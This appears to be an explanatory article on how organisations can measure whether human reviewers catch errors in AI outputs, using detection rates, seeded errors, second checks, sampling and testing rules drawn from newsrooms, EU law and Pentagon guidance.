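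Gaube and colleagues designed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can help find such risks before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how many errors the overseers would catch.

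Human oversight is judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is for a person to take over when the AI fails. Spotting the AI's errors is harder, and hardest of all is achieving synergy, in which the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Experiments on combining people with AI suggest that synergy is unusual when the AI alone does better than the person alone.

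### Four measures and 1,000 summaries

Four measures describe most of what a reviewer does. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. False corrections are changes to outputs that were already right. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer passes unchanged. Time per item is how long the reviewer spends on each output.

Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain an error. A reviewer fixes 70 of the errors but also changes 45 correct summaries. The table compares this reviewer with one who changes 115 summaries at random and one who changes any summary that looks slightly odd.

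| | Reviewer | Random changes | Eager colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, of 100 | 70 | about 12 | 85 |
| Sound summaries changed, of 900 | 45 | about 103 | 135 |
| Acceptance rate | 88.5% | 88.5% | 78% |
| Errors remaining | 30 | about 88 | 15 |

The reviewer's edits and the random changes produce the same acceptance rate, but the reviewer leaves 30 errors and the random changes leave about 88. A manager who sees only that rate can't tell them apart. If the manager required a rate below 90%, an editor could meet it by making a trivial change, such as moving a comma, to every ninth summary.

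The eager colleague finds more errors than the reviewer but also makes three times as many false corrections. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, which separates people's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from their readiness to report an error. The usual measure of this ability is *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-correction rate), where the false-correction rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer changes, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is about 2.2 for the reviewer, 2.1 for the eager colleague and zero for random changes. The colleague is therefore no better at recognising errors and finds more of them by changing outputs more readily.

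Whether that is a good trade depends on the work. Rewording another 90 accurate summaries to fix another 15 errors might take a newsroom only an hour or two. In intelligence work, a false correction could mean dismissing a correct identification of a missile launcher.

None of these measures reflects how serious an error is. If the 30 remaining errors include all five summaries that name the wrong suspect, a detection rate of 70% is not very reassuring, so it makes sense to report the rate separately for each kind of error. False corrections can also introduce new errors. If nine of the reviewer's 45 do so, 39 errors reach readers instead of 30.

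Time is the easiest of the four to measure, but it is rarely measured. None of the Norwegian news organisations that Trattner asked had measured how long their checks took. Checking the 1,000 summaries at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, or about 14 minutes for every error found.

### Finding out what the reviewer missed

In real work, nobody knows that there were 100 errors. A newsroom can estimate the number by having a slower, more thorough reviewer check a random sample of the summaries the first reviewer accepted. Suppose the second reviewer examines 100 of the 885 and finds three errors. That suggests about 27 errors among all 885, and a detection rate of 70 out of 97, or 72%. But three errors in 100 could easily come from a true error rate anywhere between 1% and 8.5%, so the detection rate might be as low as 48% or as high as 89%.

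Testers can also measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs. A tester takes a summary known to be correct, changes one fact, puts it in the queue and keeps a record so that the altered summary can't be published. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. Because that range is so wide, a manager shouldn't conclude much if the same reviewer finds only 11 the following month.

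Finding 140 of 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to about 63% to 76%. At one seeded error per working day, a test with 20 errors would take four weeks and a test with 200 would take 40 weeks. Pooling the results of ten editors would be much faster but would measure the detection rate of the whole desk, not of any one editor.

Airports have used the same idea for years. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot the object are told at once that it was fictitious, and those who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training. Many countries require such systems, but some of the inserted images look unrealistic, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta,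 Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners might then learn to recognise poor editing rather than the threats themselves.

The kinds of errors planted in a test can decide its result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test 11 AI review systems. His first errors were too easy to find for the test to be useful. He made it harder partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. On the harder test, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. A newsroom that plants only wrong dates could likewise get a high detection rate without learning whether its reviewers would notice missing context.

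*Counting the Bandages* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, uses seeded errors that a financial desk would recognise. They include a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure and two digits in the wrong order.

A test also needs items without errors, so that it can measure false alarms. Litvak did not measure these. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors, but nobody established how many of its other comments were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design in this respect. It used 45 altered and 15 clean copies in each of two fields, so the researchers could also count complaints about unaltered papers.

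Testers should also decide before they start what counts as catching an error. For example, an editor who writes "check this?" beside a wrong figure and then approves the story has noticed something but has not stopped the error.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target in pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test in which half of the summaries contain errors could therefore greatly overstate the share of errors an editor catches in ordinary work. Putting errors in one summary in ten would distort the result less, but still somewhat if only one in a hundred normally contains an error.

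### When a second check helps

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, and the second checks everything the first has passed. If their misses are independent, the first leaves 30 of 100 errors and the second leaves 30% of those, or nine. A third such reviewer would leave fewer than three.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are visible only in a document that neither reviewer can open. Each reviewer finds 70 of the other 80, so each still has a detection rate of 70%. Both miss the 20 hidden errors and about one other, which leaves about 21 errors, more than twice as many as the simple multiplication gave.

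AI reviewers seem to miss some of the same errors. In Litvak's test, the 11 systems together found 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. Seven errors escaped all 11 systems, and all seven were omissions. If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance of even one error escaping all of them would have been only about 1.5%, calculated by multiplying their miss rates. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors.

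An organisation can check its own reviewers in the same way by giving two reviewers the same seeded errors separately and comparing which ones they miss. If each misses 30 of 100 and about nine of those are the same, their misses look independent. If 21 are the same, the reviewers probably share a blind spot, and giving the second reviewer another source would help more than adding a third reviewer.

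A second reviewer may also do less because someone has already checked the work. Psychologists call this social loafing, which *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines as putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Researchers can test for it by hiding the first reviewer's marks from some second reviewers. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments with the marks hidden and with them visible.

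Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars organisations that use AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. It is important that the checks are separate, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake.

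### The hours behind a thousand checks

Reviewing a thousand items a day takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, which is less than one person's shift, but 333 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that says it reviews a thousand targets a day could be spending either amount of time on each, so it would be useful to ask how many reviewers are on duty.

Reviewers' workload could grow. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven that gives a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. Spending 20 minutes on each target would require more than 200 reviewers.

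Few organisations can spend 20 minutes on every item, but they can choose which items get that long. If 100 of the 1,000 get 20 minutes and the other 900 get 20 seconds, the total is about 38 hours, or a day's work for five people. The 100 should include the riskiest items and a few picked at random, because otherwise nobody would learn whether the 900 contain serious errors.

*Counting the Bandages* gives a simple way to decide when a full check is worth the time. The AI reviewer in the paper, a version of Claude, was told that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile if the chance that the draft contains an error is above 27 divided by 600, or 4.5%. If a missed error wasted 100 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.45%.

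The AI reviewers checked more as the stated error rate rose, but nearly every review checked either nothing or everything. Reviews with only one lookup found about a third of the seeded errors, while those with nine found all of them. People may behave differently, but these results suggest that an editor could satisfy a rule to "open a source" with one lookup and still miss most of the errors.

The calculation suits a financial news desk better than a military targeting cell. A commander can't measure the value of a civilian's life in hours of staff time, and the legal standard is which precautions were feasible rather than which took the least time.

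### Patterns that no single output reveals

Reviewers who look at one text at a time cannot detect some faults, however long they spend. One example is gender bias in translation, James Fletcher of the BBC told the Reuters Institute.

A small bias in an AI tool can be hard to detect without a large sample. Suppose a tool has to choose a pronoun for people whose sex the original text does not mention, and it should choose "he" half the time. In ten texts, chance alone could easily move the share of "he" by 30 percentage points in either direction. In 100 texts the margin is about ten points, and in 10,000 it is about one. If the tool writes "he" in 55% of cases, an editor would probably not notice the bias in the 100 texts read in a week, but it would be obvious in 10,000.

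Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants a human in the loop "across the output where you can see patterns", in addition to the person who checks each text. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and assign it to people who can retrain or redesign the tool. An editor who corrects a pronoun usually can't fix the model that produced it.

Factchequeado runs a batch check of this kind on its chatbot every two weeks. The Reuters Institute reports this schedule but not how many wrong answers the checks find.

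A batch check works best if the newsroom decides beforehand what result would make it act. The ICO recommends that organisations document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. For example, a newsroom might check 200 random answers every fortnight and switch the chatbot off if more than six are wrong. If 1% of all answers are wrong, fewer than 1% of checks would lead to a shutdown by chance. If the error rate rose to 5%, about seven in eight checks would lead to a shutdown.

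### Testing people and software together

The Pentagon has long tested equipment, but a detector's score does not measure how well the person using it performs. In the earlier example of satellite images, software flagged 95% of the launchers and an analyst recognised 90% of those, so together they found about 86%. Testing the software alone would have produced the 95% figure without showing that the analyst removed nine out of ten false alarms.

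Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) also argue, in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, that testing has focused on the technical product and not on how it fits in with its operators, which may affect performance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations.

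The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the areas testers need to cover. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. A tester could measure this by giving operators both correct and incorrect flags and counting how often they accept each kind.

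The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, said in a slide presentation that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers therefore have to estimate how a system will behave in conditions they never tried, and how a person will react to it.

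Kane and Chaudhry worry that even these tests may not take place. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive any testing requirement not set by statute, and required the department to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release. At one seeded error per working day, 30 days allows about 20 errors, which gives the very wide interval of 48% to 85%. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the June presidential memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable and provides no money for the work.

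The 30-day rule also makes detection rates harder to rely on, because each rate applies to a particular reviewer working with a particular model. If the new model writes more fluently or makes subtler mistakes, the old rate may no longer hold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) raises the same problem for European companies, which may have to repeat their tests after each software update or change of staff.

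### Checklists and experiments in European law

Langer and colleagues discuss Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Among other things, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override an output. The act does not cover military systems, and most newsroom tools are not high-risk, but proving that reviewers can do these things is the same problem in both fields.

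An auditor could turn these duties into a checklist covering whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, whether the reviewer has had training, and whether there is a stop button. A company could pass after an hour's presentation, and its reviewers might still miss most of the errors. Langer and colleagues contrast this checklist with an empirical test, in which reviewers work with the system for a set time and the tester records whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

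An experiment gives much better evidence than a checklist but costs far more. It needs people who know how to design experiments, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the answers are unclear. A small newspaper, for example, could first ask whether editors have the original article open when they check a summary. If they don't, the newspaper doesn't need an experiment to learn that they miss omissions.

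Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. An organisation can reduce this risk by writing down an acceptable detection rate before the test.

### Published, secret and unmeasured

The Pentagon's guidebooks, the European rules and the research frameworks all describe how to test human oversight, and all are public. Results from working reviewers are much harder to find. No newsroom seems to have published what share of errors its editors catch.

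The Pentagon does not appear to have released figures on how many bad target nominations Maven's users catch, if it has measured this. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that analysts missed 40% of a certain kind of decoy, for example, would build more of them. But the Pentagon could give the figures to Congress in a closed session, and it could publish how many people it tested and how often without revealing any weakness.

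Some tests of human oversight may not exist, even in secret. Officers who spoke to +972 said, in a disputed account, that the Israeli army tested Lavender's accuracy on a sample of names. They did not mention any test of whether the people approving the names could recognise the wrong ones.

### If reviewers know about the test

People may work more carefully when they know someone is counting their mistakes. An editor who expects an error planted as a test will check sources they would normally skip, so the measured detection rate will be higher than their usual rate.

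A newsroom can reduce the problem by making the test permanent. If editors know that test errors may appear on any day but not when, the test measures how they normally work, and the extra care it prompts is a benefit. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* raises the possibility that inserted targets also help people find real ones. The newsroom can also recheck a random sample of last month's approvals, which cannot affect work that editors have already done.

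If editors can lose their jobs for missing seeded errors, they have every reason to change anything doubtful, even if it is correct. Managers should therefore count false corrections as well. They should also not rank editors on only 20 seeded errors each, because the difference between finding 14 and finding 10 could easily be chance.

### If a planted error escapes

Seeded errors can be dangerous in live work. A false accusation that a tester puts into a news queue could end up on the website. A fictitious launcher in a wartime target queue could take up minutes that analysts need for a real one, or someone could attack its supposed location.

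In a newsroom test, the publishing system can block the altered text even if the editor approves it, and the tester can choose mistakes that would do little harm if the block failed, such as a wrong attendance figure for a concert. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information, as one way to make sure human review is meaningful.

An army should not run this kind of test in a live target queue. It can replay old cases on a separate copy of the system, or place real vehicles and decoys on a training range and ask analysts to find them. These tests are safer but less realistic, because the analysts are not under attack. Detection rates are probably higher in a quiet exercise than in a real campaign, so a poor result in an exercise is more informative than a good one.

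### If nobody ever learns the truth

Testers who plant an error, such as a wrong date, can check whether a reviewer catches it because they know the right answer. Reviewers' decisions about air strikes can be harder to score, because nobody may ever establish whether a man who was killed was a militant.

Testing reviewers only on cases that investigators have settled is a partial solution, but those cases tend to be easier. Satellite images can confirm that a building was a school, but they can't show a man's allegiance. An army could also ask a panel of experienced analysts to judge old cases independently, without telling them what the original reviewer decided. Agreement among the analysts would be some evidence that their judgment is correct, but only if they did not all rely on the same database entry.

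Some decisions have no correct answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Editors have the same difficulty when they decide whether to name a 17-year-old suspect. If a newsroom gave ten editors the same draft, and six would name him and four would not, it could not calculate a detection rate from their answers. It could still count how many noticed that he was 17.
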